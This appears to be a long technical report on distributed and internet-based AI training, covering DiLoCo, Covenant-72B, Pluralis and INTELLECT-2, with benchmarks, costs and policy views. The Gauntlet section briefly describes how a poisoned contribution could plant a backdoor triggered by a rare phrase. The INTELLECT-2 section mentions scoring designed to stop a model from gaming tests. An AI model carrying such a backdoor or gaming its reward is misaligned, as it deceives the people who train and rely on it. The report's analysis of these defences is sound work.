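The failure simulations are relevant mainly to giant companies. As a rule of thumb, a job split into eight independent parts loses about as much time to failures as an undivided job on an eighth of the chips. Splitting the job is valuable with 1.2 million chips, where something breaks more than once a minute. At Meta's failure rate and 17 minutes per interruption, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would lose about 0.6% of its training time, so its owner would gain little from a more robust method.

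### Old chips, new chips and temporary chips

In a bust, a buyer's clusters would probably contain different generations of chips. Ordinary data parallelism handles this mixture badly because each step takes as long as the slowest cluster. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on a 2-billion-parameter model, with four copies on each of two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest copy ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation.

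When the syncer waited for all eight copies, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one copy was ready, the chips worked all the time, but the model's average on image benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the short waiting period brought this average back to 37.0% and kept the chips fully busy. The text average was then 55.3%, slightly above the 54.4% from waiting for all eight copies.

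The speeds in this test differed much less than those of an H100 and a B200. An owner could compensate by putting more than twice as many GPUs in the H100 cluster as in the B200 cluster, so that both finish a step at about the same time. Google made a similar adjustment for the chips' different amounts of memory. A cluster of V100s would be harder to include, because it would need very many chips and a lot of electricity to keep up.

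Decoupled DiLoCo can also use clusters that are available only part of the time. In another test, Google kept four copies of a 2-billion-parameter model running throughout and added others in a pattern that imitated spare capacity at night. Training took 25% less time with four extra copies and 38% less with twelve, and benchmark scores hardly changed. Under ordinary training, four extra copies saved no time, because each added copy interrupted the job while it received the current weights. Someone with one permanent cluster could therefore rent others cheaply when they would otherwise sit idle.

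### Core Automation's two clusters

Google built and owned all the clusters in its tests and controlled them with its own software, so a startup's run is better evidence of what a newcomer could do. In November 2026 Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two dissimilar clusters about 9,000 miles apart. The company describes the run in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*.

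Distance alone barely slows this kind of training. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, according to Epoch AI, so a round trip over 9,000 miles takes at least 0.15 seconds. That delay would make tensor parallelism impractical, but it is negligible for clusters that train independently for minutes at a time.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. At 2 bytes per parameter, the changes to a 32-billion-parameter model come to 64 GB, which takes about 100 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. Waiting that long after every step would slow training severely. Spreading the transfer over 24 steps reduces it to about 4 seconds per step, and most or all of that can overlap with computation.

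Two clusters are also the easiest case for DiLoCo, and joining ten small ones would be a much harder test. In the study by Charles and colleagues, splitting the training of a 2.4-billion-parameter model two ways gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, and the penalty for splitting shrank as models grew. If that trend continues to 32 billion parameters, a two-way split should barely reduce quality.

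Core Automation is a newcomer compared with Google but far richer than a typical buyer of secondhand servers. It wants AI agents to do much of the work of AI research, such as designing experiments and writing code. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Core Automation had raised $100 million by May 2026 from investors including Nvidia, and was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million. A company with that much funding can hire people who know how to make two different clusters work together.

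### How large companies join their sites

The largest companies usually solve the same problem by buying faster links. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings using ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis says Google has grouped its largest AI data centres in two regions, one in Ohio and one around the border of Iowa and Nebraska. In the second region, three sites are about 15 miles from each other and a fourth is about 50 miles away, and Google was upgrading its sites there with high-bandwidth fibre. NVIDIA has tested the approach over a much longer distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

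Power is the main reason for building this way. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. Smaller providers are also joining sites. *Scale-across AI*, a case study from DriveNets, which sells the equipment, describes how the neocloud WhiteFiber joined two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster. If a company like WhiteFiber failed, the link between its sites could be worth preserving along with the GPUs.

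Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run shows why ordinary training can work over thousands of kilometres if the builder has enough money. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens would take only about 1.8 million steps, and each could last up to five seconds in a 100-day run. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, and communication between sites would add at most 5% to the training time.

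DiLoCo could reduce the capacity such a network needs, but the owner would save little relative to the cost of the project. If the sites exchanged a twenty-fourth of the model at each step and used the whole step to send it, they would need about 10,000 Gbps instead of 6 million. One pair of fibres can carry that, whereas Epoch AI's design uses about 120 pairs. Using fewer fibres would save little because burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, while the fibre and its casing cost only $6,700. Even if the fibre and switches were free, the owner would save about $150 million on a project whose servers cost $150 billion.

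Epoch AI found that a new data centre of more than 200 megawatts can wait over 55 months for a grid connection, which favours several smaller sites with spare power. Electricity companies also worry about building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. But several sites need more permits, have more links that can fail and are harder to engineer. A single campus can also run any future training method that needs constant communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to join distant ones only when they run out of power.

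### The smallest cluster that can take part

In every version of DiLoCo described here, each cluster must hold a full copy of the model and everything needed to train it. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB. Seven H100s have enough memory for that but would leave little room for intermediate results, so two nodes are a more realistic minimum. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 200 H100s in each cluster, however many clusters there are.

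Compute sets a second minimum. If eight clusters share a job, each has to do about an eighth of the arithmetic. The table shows both minimums for a run of 100 days. It assumes 400 trillion useful operations per second for each H100, as in Meta's run, or 21.5% MFU for Marin's mixture-of-experts model:

| Model and training text | H100s to hold one copy | H100s per cluster for the compute, with eight clusters |
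|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1: 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2 | 3 |
| Marin 32B: 6.4 trillion tokens | 7 | 45 |
| Marin 535B: 23 billion active parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 107 | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: 15.6 trillion tokens | 81 | 1,375 |

INTELLECT-1 is small enough to train across eight single servers. Marin's 535B run could be repeated on eight clusters of at least 170 H100s (about 22 servers) each, or on twelve clusters of about 113. Splitting the GPUs among many more clusters would leave each one too small to hold the model. Traffic to and from the model's experts would stay inside each cluster, but the links between servers there might be too slow to keep MFU at 21.5%. Between clusters, the run would need roughly 7 Gbps with 4-bit compression, or 28 Gbps without it.

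Such a project looks feasible, but it would go well beyond the published tests. The largest run for which Google reported both benchmark scores and Decoupled DiLoCo's performance used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, around 1/80 of Marin's total. Eight sites would also need eight power supplies and someone to repair the machines at each. Smaller owners could pool their clusters instead of buying all of them, but sharing a run with strangers requires additional methods to compress the data and check each contribution.

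### Who would gain

With DiLoCo, a newcomer could buy clusters that are each too small for pretraining and train one model across them. In a bust, a lender selling a cluster of 200 H100s would probably find few buyers who wanted it for pretraining. It would be worth more to someone who already had several similar clusters and could add it to a run. That buyer would lose this advantage if the method became routine, because other bidders would want such clusters too. Prices would rise, and established companies could outbid newcomers for small clusters as well as large ones.

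Companies that already own many clusters have the most to gain at first. Douillard presents the method as a way for Google to use spare capacity wherever it is and to keep older chips useful for longer. Google already has the chips, the network links between its data centres and the software that coordinates them. It can also test a new method on a thousand chips before risking a large run, while a newcomer might need most of its hardware for the tests.

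DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the total amount of computation. If the largest run of late 2026 were split among eight clusters, each would still need about 150,000 GB200s. Only a few companies could assemble that many, and they can afford dedicated fibre. The newcomers with the most to gain are organisations that could afford a run of Marin's size but can't find all the GPUs in one place, such as a group of universities or a country with several modest computing centres.

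## Covenant-72B: pretraining over the public internet

Owners who have only one server each could pool them, even if they are strangers in different countries. Covenant AI, a startup, organised a pretraining run of this kind and announced the resulting dense model, which has 72 billion parameters, on 10 March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest pretraining run that separate contributors had yet carried out over the internet.

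The run used Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for computing work. It keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

### Twenty servers at a time

Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which is one modern server. Every participant trained a full copy of the model, which takes about 1,150 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. That fits in the 1,536 GB on eight B200s but not in the 640 GB on eight H100s.

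At least 70 participants contributed at some point. On average, 24 servers submitted work in each round and the software used the work of 17. It could use at most 20, so no more than about 160 B200s contributed to any one update, unless some participants supplied more than the minimum.

The closest predecessor was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which also joined servers over the internet but accepted only approved contributors:

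| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Total compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Servers at one time | Up to 14, with eight H100s each | Up to 20, with eight B200s each |
| Training steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Calculation per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
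| Exchange per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

Each server processed about 12 million tokens per round, so the run needed roughly 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions. A B200 did useful work at about 24% of its peak speed during the calculation phase, slightly better than in Marin's run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives a mid-2026 market rate of $50 an hour per server. At that rate, the active servers would have cost about $2.4 million in total.

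According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the participants used home internet connections. But few households could power or afford such a server. Strangers could join the run only if they could buy or rent data-centre hardware.

Open participation also made planning harder. Fewer servers joined than the team expected, so it had to lengthen the training schedule partway through to reach its target number of tokens.

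### How SparseLoCo shrinks the updates

At 32 bits per number, a full set of changes to 72 billion parameters is 288 GB. Covenant's training method, SparseLoCo, cut this to about 2 GB. It works like DiLoCo, except that each server sends only a small part of its changes:

1. Each server trains its copy of the model for 30 steps and works out how much each weight has changed.
2. It adds the changes left unsent from earlier rounds, after shrinking them by 5%.
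3. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest changes in each block.
4. It rounds each of these changes to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and sends them with their positions in the block.
5. It saves everything it did not send, including the rounding errors, for the next round.
6. Every server downloads the selected contributions, averages them and applies the average to the weights from the start of the round. All the copies are then identical again.

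In symbols, if Δ is a server's change in this round and *e* is its saved remainder:

- Sent: *s* = round(top 64 of each block of (0.95 × *e* + Δ))
- New remainder: *e*(new) = 0.95 × *e* + Δ − *s*
- New weights: θ(new) = θ(old) − α × average of *s* over the servers

The outer learning rate, α, was 1 for most of the run. The team lowered it to 0.65 late in training, when progress had begun to stall.

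An example with four weights, of which the server may send one per round, shows what the remainder does. Rounding is left out:

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in round 1 | **0.50** | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Saved after sending A | 0 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Change in round 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Round 2 change plus 95% of the saved amount | 0.25 | 0.195 | **−0.485** | 0.0975 |

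Because the server keeps the remainder, the two smaller changes to C add up and it sends them together in round 2, instead of sending A again. If a weight keeps moving in the same direction, the server therefore eventually sends its accumulated change.

Each number sent takes 14 bits, 12 for its position in a block of 4,096 and 2 for its value. The servers send 64 numbers per block, which takes 64 × 14, or 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would take 4,096 × 32, or 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as much. Because the servers exchange changes only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent 32-bit gradients at every step.

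*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of the method on a model with 512 million parameters. Choosing 3% of the changes at random, instead of the largest 3%, raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Two-bit numbers gave the same loss as 32-bit numbers, but one-bit numbers raised it to 4.79. The remainder also served the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum, because it carries part of each round's movement into later rounds. Simply adding this kind of compression to ordinary DiLoCo worked badly.

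The published link speeds don't fit the rest of the account. Lidin and colleagues report that no server exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. At those speeds, downloading up to 19 contributions of 2 GB each would take a server up to ten minutes, and uploading its own would take more than two. A 70-second exchange would roughly fit 500 and 110 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast and equivalent to a good business connection. At the stated speeds, the GPUs would have spent about 62% of their time computing. That is still usable, so the method does not depend on the faster links, although the 94.5% figure probably does.

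Downloads also grow with the number of participants. With 200 servers instead of 20, each would have to download ten times as much data per round, unless an intermediary averaged the contributions first.

### How Gauntlet checks and pays strangers

A participant who is paid for contributions has a reason to fake them, and a hostile one could try to ruin the model. Covenant defended against both with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025).

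A computer called a validator keeps its own copy of the model. Repeating everyone's training would take as much computing as the training itself, so the validator runs light checks on many participants and a test that takes more computing on a few chosen at random.

The **low-compute checks** test whether a contribution arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model is up to date. For the last check, each participant sends the validator two numbers from every block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own.

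The **loss test** measures whether a contribution improves the model. The validator measures the model's loss on some random text, applies a scaled-down version of the contribution, and measures the loss again:

Score = loss before − loss after

These scores fluctuate a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it tested together. It then uses that ranking to update each participant's long-term rating.

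The **copying test** catches participants who resubmit someone else's work. Each participant must train on assigned texts in each round. An honest contribution should improve the model more on those texts than on random ones, while a copied one should show no such advantage. The validator keeps a running average of each participant's results, which in the 2025 design also drops by a quarter each time the participant fails a separate check that takes little compute.

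A participant's final score is the rating multiplied by this running average. In the first version, pay was proportional to the square of a participant's margin over the lowest score, so someone with twice the margin earned four times as much. This rewarded people for combining their GPUs into one strong entry instead of registering many weak ones. Only the top scorers' contributions went into the model.

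Gauntlet scores participants on their results regardless of how they train, so they could earn more by finding a better training method. This also means that some honest work is wasted. In an average Covenant round, about 30% of active servers did not affect the model, some because they were spares ready to replace participants who dropped out.

The researchers acknowledge that the system could miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad contribution could get through before the sender's score fell. Covenant limited the damage by scaling contributions to a similar size, but that would not stop a subtler attack. An update that slightly improves the model on ordinary text could also teach it to misbehave after a rare phrase, and a test on random text would be unlikely to reveal this.

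Parts of the system were also centralised, even though its participants were scattered. In the 2025 design, the validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake chose the list of top contributors. All the updates in both runs passed through cloud storage, which Cloudflare provided for Covenant. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor, accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling it, and sold about $10 million of TAO. According to BlockEden.xyz, TAO lost at least a fifth of its value within hours. Other participants restarted Covenant's projects from the public code, but the episode shows a weakness of paying for compute in a token, since a fall in the token's price cuts everyone's pay at once.

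### A 2023-level model in 2026

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two from ordinary data centres: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, and K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters whose developers published their report in 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, without examples in the prompt:

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
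| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun means) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |
| *Training compute, FLOP* | *4.8 × 10²³* | *8.4 × 10²³* | *5.5 × 10²³* | *6 × 10²²* |

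Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute, probably in part because its training data was newer. Sarfi and colleagues reported an earlier MMLU score for the model of only 61.1, after about a trillion tokens. Much of the later rise in that score may come from the final phase of training, which used 14 billion tokens of better data, including instructions, code and mathematics.

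After fine-tuning for conversation, the model scored 26.3% on the MATH test, ahead of K2's 19.1% and LLaMA-2-70B's 10.7%. On the easier GSM8K, it scored 63.9%, between LLaMA-2-70B's 52.2% and K2's 79.0%.

Both comparison models were far from the frontier by March 2026. Grok 4, from 2025, had used about 600 times as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B and 900 times as much as K2. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* that in 2023 or 2024 people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B. He contrasted its 160 or so chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for a frontier model. Much better open-weight models were already free to download.

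### The missing baselines

A comparison with LLaMA-2-70B can't show how much training over the internet reduces quality, because the two models differ in data, design and length of training. Measuring that requires a baseline in which the same model is trained on the same text in one data centre. Early internet runs generally lacked one. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) noted that the resulting models did worse than others of similar size, but that their developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether the models did worse because they were trained over the internet or because of other differences in how they were built.

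Sarfi and colleagues have since provided careful baselines for small models. They tuned ordinary training, DiLoCo and SparseLoCo separately, then trained the same 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with each. The table shows the lowest loss they reached:

| Copies of the model | Ordinary training | SparseLoCo, 15 steps | DiLoCo, 15 steps | SparseLoCo, 50 steps | DiLoCo, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
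| 8 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| 32 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.93 |

With eight copies and frequent exchanges, SparseLoCo almost equalled ordinary training. The gap grew with more copies and longer periods between exchanges, both of which are unavoidable when training over the internet. At 2 billion parameters, with 16 copies and 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training.

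Covenant's settings were less favourable than the best ones in these tests. It sent 1.6% of the changes from up to 20 copies, with 30 steps between exchanges. In the small model, sending that share from 16 copies gave a loss of 2.76 with 15 steps and 2.92 with 50. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate splitting better under DiLoCo, so the drop in quality at 72 billion parameters was probably smaller. Nobody has measured it, because a second run of that size would have cost too much.

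In the one direct comparison at a practical scale, Nous Research trained one version of its Hermes 4.3 model over the internet and another centrally. The internet version did better on a set of tests (Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*). But this was post-training of an existing model, a much smaller job than pretraining. The objection is therefore much weaker for small models but still has some force for large ones.

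### Splitting the model among small machines

SparseLoCo reduces network traffic but not memory use, since every participant must hold the whole model. The company Pluralis Research instead splits the model, putting a few layers on each device, as pipelines in large clusters do. Several devices hold the same layers, so the others can take over if one drops out.

This is difficult because data must cross the internet in both directions for every batch, not just once every 20 minutes. Pluralis restricts the numbers passed between devices to a set of patterns that it can describe with a hundredth of the data. Devices that hold the same layers keep them similar by averaging small parts of their weights while training continues.

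Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by the six-FLOP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| May 2026 | 8 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part in the first, and a card with 16 GB of memory was enough to join. An old V100 has that much, so this approach, unlike Covenant's method, lets individual cards take part in pretraining.

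*Agora* (2026) explains that Pluralis ran the 8-billion-parameter model mainly to test whether its system could sustain a realistic workload. The swarm was still small. At one point, according to the run's Pluralis dashboard, its combined peak speed equalled that of about 29 H100s, and Pluralis itself operated 92% of that capacity. The chips ran at 20.5% of their peak, about half the 40% that the dashboard gives for eight H100s in one server, so a single cluster could have done the same work with half as many chips.

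Cruz describes a test by a company called Macrocosmos, which split a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters, and trained it on 48 single A100s in five US data centres. While training, it ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place, but after every 100 minutes of training it paused for 22 minutes to combine the copies of the model. The test covered only 1.1 billion tokens over about two days. At that speed, training on Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would take about four years, even without the pauses.

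Cruz argues that Covenant's method excludes most people because a participant needs a $50-an-hour server instead of a $1.25-an-hour A100. But training on A100s would not be cheaper, because at those rents Covenant's B200 servers did at least as much useful arithmetic per dollar. A glut could make A100s the cheaper option if they lost more of their value than B200s and their owners had cheap electricity.

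### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs since

When Epoch AI made its forecast in December 2025, Covenant's run was under way and the largest completed internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. But internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

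Epoch AI doubted that it would, because it thought gathering enough compute was harder than coping with slow links. Its two precedents, Folding@home and Bitcoin, suggest ceilings of about 30 and 3,000 times the size of the largest training network of 2025. Networks that large, combined with longer runs, would allow 50 to 5,000 times more training compute. Epoch AI thought this left room for three to six years of rapid growth. At a steady 20-fold a year, though, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth would have to slow before then.

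Epoch AI put the throughput of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 1/300 of a frontier data centre's, which looks about ten times too high. At that speed, the whole training run would have taken only six days. Covenant's published settings imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or roughly 1/4,000 of a frontier data centre's. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's comparison with Folding@home.

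Adding participants also lowers the quality of the model trained with a given amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo copy to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

Training Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. No later internet run with published figures appears to have used more. For the largest internet run to keep growing 20-fold a year, it would have had to reach several times 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026, about as much as Marin's run in a single cluster. Frontier runs have grown in the meantime, so the gap between them and internet runs has probably widened to around 10,000-fold.

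The most impressive later result came from a different method. After Covenant AI left, the remaining participants in its part of Bittensor announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026, but the model they published in August had 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the 70-day contest that produced it. Each participant downloaded the current best version, trained it privately in any way they liked, and submitted the result. A new version replaced the old one only if it predicted text better by a clear margin, which happened in 203 of 2,163 attempts.

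The finished model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1%, despite having about an eighth of the parameters. Participants never had to train in step, so slow connections hardly mattered. However, the developers don't disclose the total compute or the training data, and don't report checking the data for test questions. The contest is a promising way to combine strangers' efforts, but it doesn't pool their GPUs into one larger machine, so each participant still has to be able to train the whole model.

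In a glut, owners with idle servers would join an internet run for much lower pay. At Covenant's efficiency, about 70 servers with eight B200s each, running for 100 days, could match the compute of Marin's 535B run. But anyone who could buy all 70 would do better to put them in one building, where they could train a larger model without the loss of quality. Internet training is mainly useful when the servers belong to people who can't or won't move them.

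### Two views of the policy problem

Governments that want to oversee powerful AI often focus on compute, because large data centres are easy to find. Kryś and colleagues worry that training without a central coordinator would weaken this approach. Advanced abilities could spread to more people, and nobody would be able to switch off a dangerous training run. A single developer could also use low-communication methods to split a large run among several cloud providers and stay below a legal threshold at each. They also see benefits, including less concentration of power, but still expect the companies with the most chips to lead.

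The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider such fears overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud providers also know who rents large amounts from them. Covenant's run fits this view, since it depended on expensive servers and one storage company, and produced a model far behind the frontier. A bust that scattered chips among thousands of owners would make them harder to track, although most owners would hold too few to matter individually. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make decentralized training a concern sooner, because it requires much less communication between chips than pretraining.

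## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered GPUs

Slow links hinder reinforcement learning much less than pretraining, because most of the GPUs only run the model. In spring 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used strangers' machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of runs that started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

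### The training loop

This kind of training needs tasks whose answers a program can check. INTELLECT-2 had 285,000 of them, mostly maths problems with known answers, plus 26,000 programming problems with tests. Each round had four steps:

1. Copies of the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 attempts in total.
2. A checker gave each attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program that passed only some of its tests also got 0, so the model couldn't earn points by memorising a few of them.
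3. A trainer updated the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The trainer sent the new weights to the machines that wrote the attempts.

In step 3, the trainer compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The method, GRPO, in its simplest form uses this measure:

Advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. INTELLECT-2's software discarded such groups and requested more attempts until it had a full batch.

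### Why the attempts can come from anywhere

The machines that generate attempts never need each other's results. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of adding servers for a later run. Total output soon levelled off when standard software coordinated the servers, but grew in proportion to their number when each ran independently.

The finished attempts are also small. If each of the 4,096 attempts had 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, the whole batch would be about 160 MB, divided among all the machines. The new weights are 62 GB, but the machines only have to download them, which suits home connections because their uploads are usually slow.

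The model writes its attempts one token at a time, which is slow, so this step usually takes most of the GPUs. INTELLECT-3 used 44 servers for writing and 16 to update the weights, and the split in Microsoft's MAI job was even more uneven. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues report that writing took 4.5 times as much compute as training. That ratio is surprisingly high if it counts FLOP, because writing a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. The workers would have had to write 13 or 14 tokens for every one the trainer used. Discarded attempts explain some of this, but the ratio may reflect the chips' capacity rather than the arithmetic they completed.

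### Training on attempts from old weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate attempts and the trainer that updates the weights take turns, so each is idle while the other works. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets both run at the same time. The GPUs generate attempts with the latest weights they have, so the trainer learns from attempts by a slightly older version of the model. INTELLECT-2 used a lag of two steps, which gave the new weights time to reach those GPUs.

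A short lag does little harm because each update changes the model only slightly, and an older version can still find a correct solution. Before the main run, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose just as they did in synchronous training. But this was an easy test, because the model was small and the texts were at most 2,048 tokens long.

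Later runs went further, partly by correcting for the lag. For each token, the trainer calculates:

Ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

It multiplies the token's influence by this ratio, so choices count for less if the current model would rarely make them. Very large ratios can make training unstable. INTELLECT-3's training run therefore ignored tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5, and discarded attempts that involved more than eight versions of the model. Training for FireFlash, a coding model from autumn 2026, used weights up to six versions old, according to 机器之心's *64张B300、不到5天，FireFlash比肩Fable 5与GPT-6Sol，单任务成本低30倍！* (2026). The average gap between the current and older models' log probabilities was 0.065 at a lag of one version and only 0.08 at a lag of four to six.

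INTELLECT-3 also swapped in new weights while the model was still generating an attempt, so one attempt could come from several versions of the model. Each training step took about 25 minutes with these swaps and more than twice as long without them.

Some methods tolerate less lag. In INTELLECT-3's early tests with a lag of eight, an algorithm called GSPO collapsed while the team's usual one kept working. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that many methods, including forms of distillation in which a student model learns from its own attempts, need samples from the current model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running one stage of reinforcement learning asynchronously and the other synchronously.

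### Sending weights to strangers and checking their work

INTELLECT-2's trainer sent its weights to relay servers in small pieces, so the workers could start downloading before the last piece arrived. Sending the full 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, at an average speed of about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second it would take 83 minutes. The trainer finished a round in about 22 minutes, so a worker with a connection that slow would always be nearly four rounds behind.

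Newer methods reduce this download. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes sending only the stored numbers that change, since an update leaves most of them unchanged. In a live run over the public internet, this cut the data by more than a factor of 100 without affecting training. The 62 GB would shrink to about 0.6 GB, which takes 50 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. *ECHO-2* (2026) has workers pass the weights to one another, which Prime Intellect had decided against because it would reveal the workers' internet addresses to each other.

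Strangers might cheat by running a smaller or compressed model, which takes less computing power. Prime Intellect's defence, TOPLOC, requires each worker to record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Checking the text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The validator checks only a random sample, and a worker that fails a check is penalised and removed from the run.

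Other checks cover subtler tricks:

- **Writing with a small model** and using the correct one only to produce the fingerprints leaves an unusual pattern in the token probabilities, which the validator looks for.
- **Stopping early** saves computing time, so an attempt has to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- **Choosing easy tasks** is impossible because a formula assigns the tasks from the worker's address, the training step and the number of attempts it has already submitted.

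These checks are more direct than Covenant's, which could only estimate whether a contribution improved the model. But INTELLECT-2's workers ran the model's programs on their own machines and reported the scores. The paper describes only a check that those scores fall within the allowed range, so a worker might have been able to submit genuine model output with a false score.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name, two of whom appear to have co-written the paper, so many contributors must have supplied several machines or gone unnamed. The hardware varied and included full servers of H100s. The team says consumer GPUs can do this work too, although a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, more than a single gaming card holds.

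The training itself stayed on a trusted cluster. Training a model of this size takes the memory of at least seven H100s. Prime Intellect also ran the software that assigned the work, so nobody could have continued the run without the company.

### Small gains over the starting model

The system worked, but the model hardly improved:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
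| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain on the 2024 test amounts to less than one problem. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, probably because it had trained only on maths and programming. It also failed to learn to think for the number of tokens a user requested.

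Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, since Qwen had already given QwQ-32B a lot of reinforcement learning. In their tests, QwQ-32B was also less stable to train than a model from the same family without that training. That could be a problem for buyers in a glut, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have already had long reinforcement learning runs.

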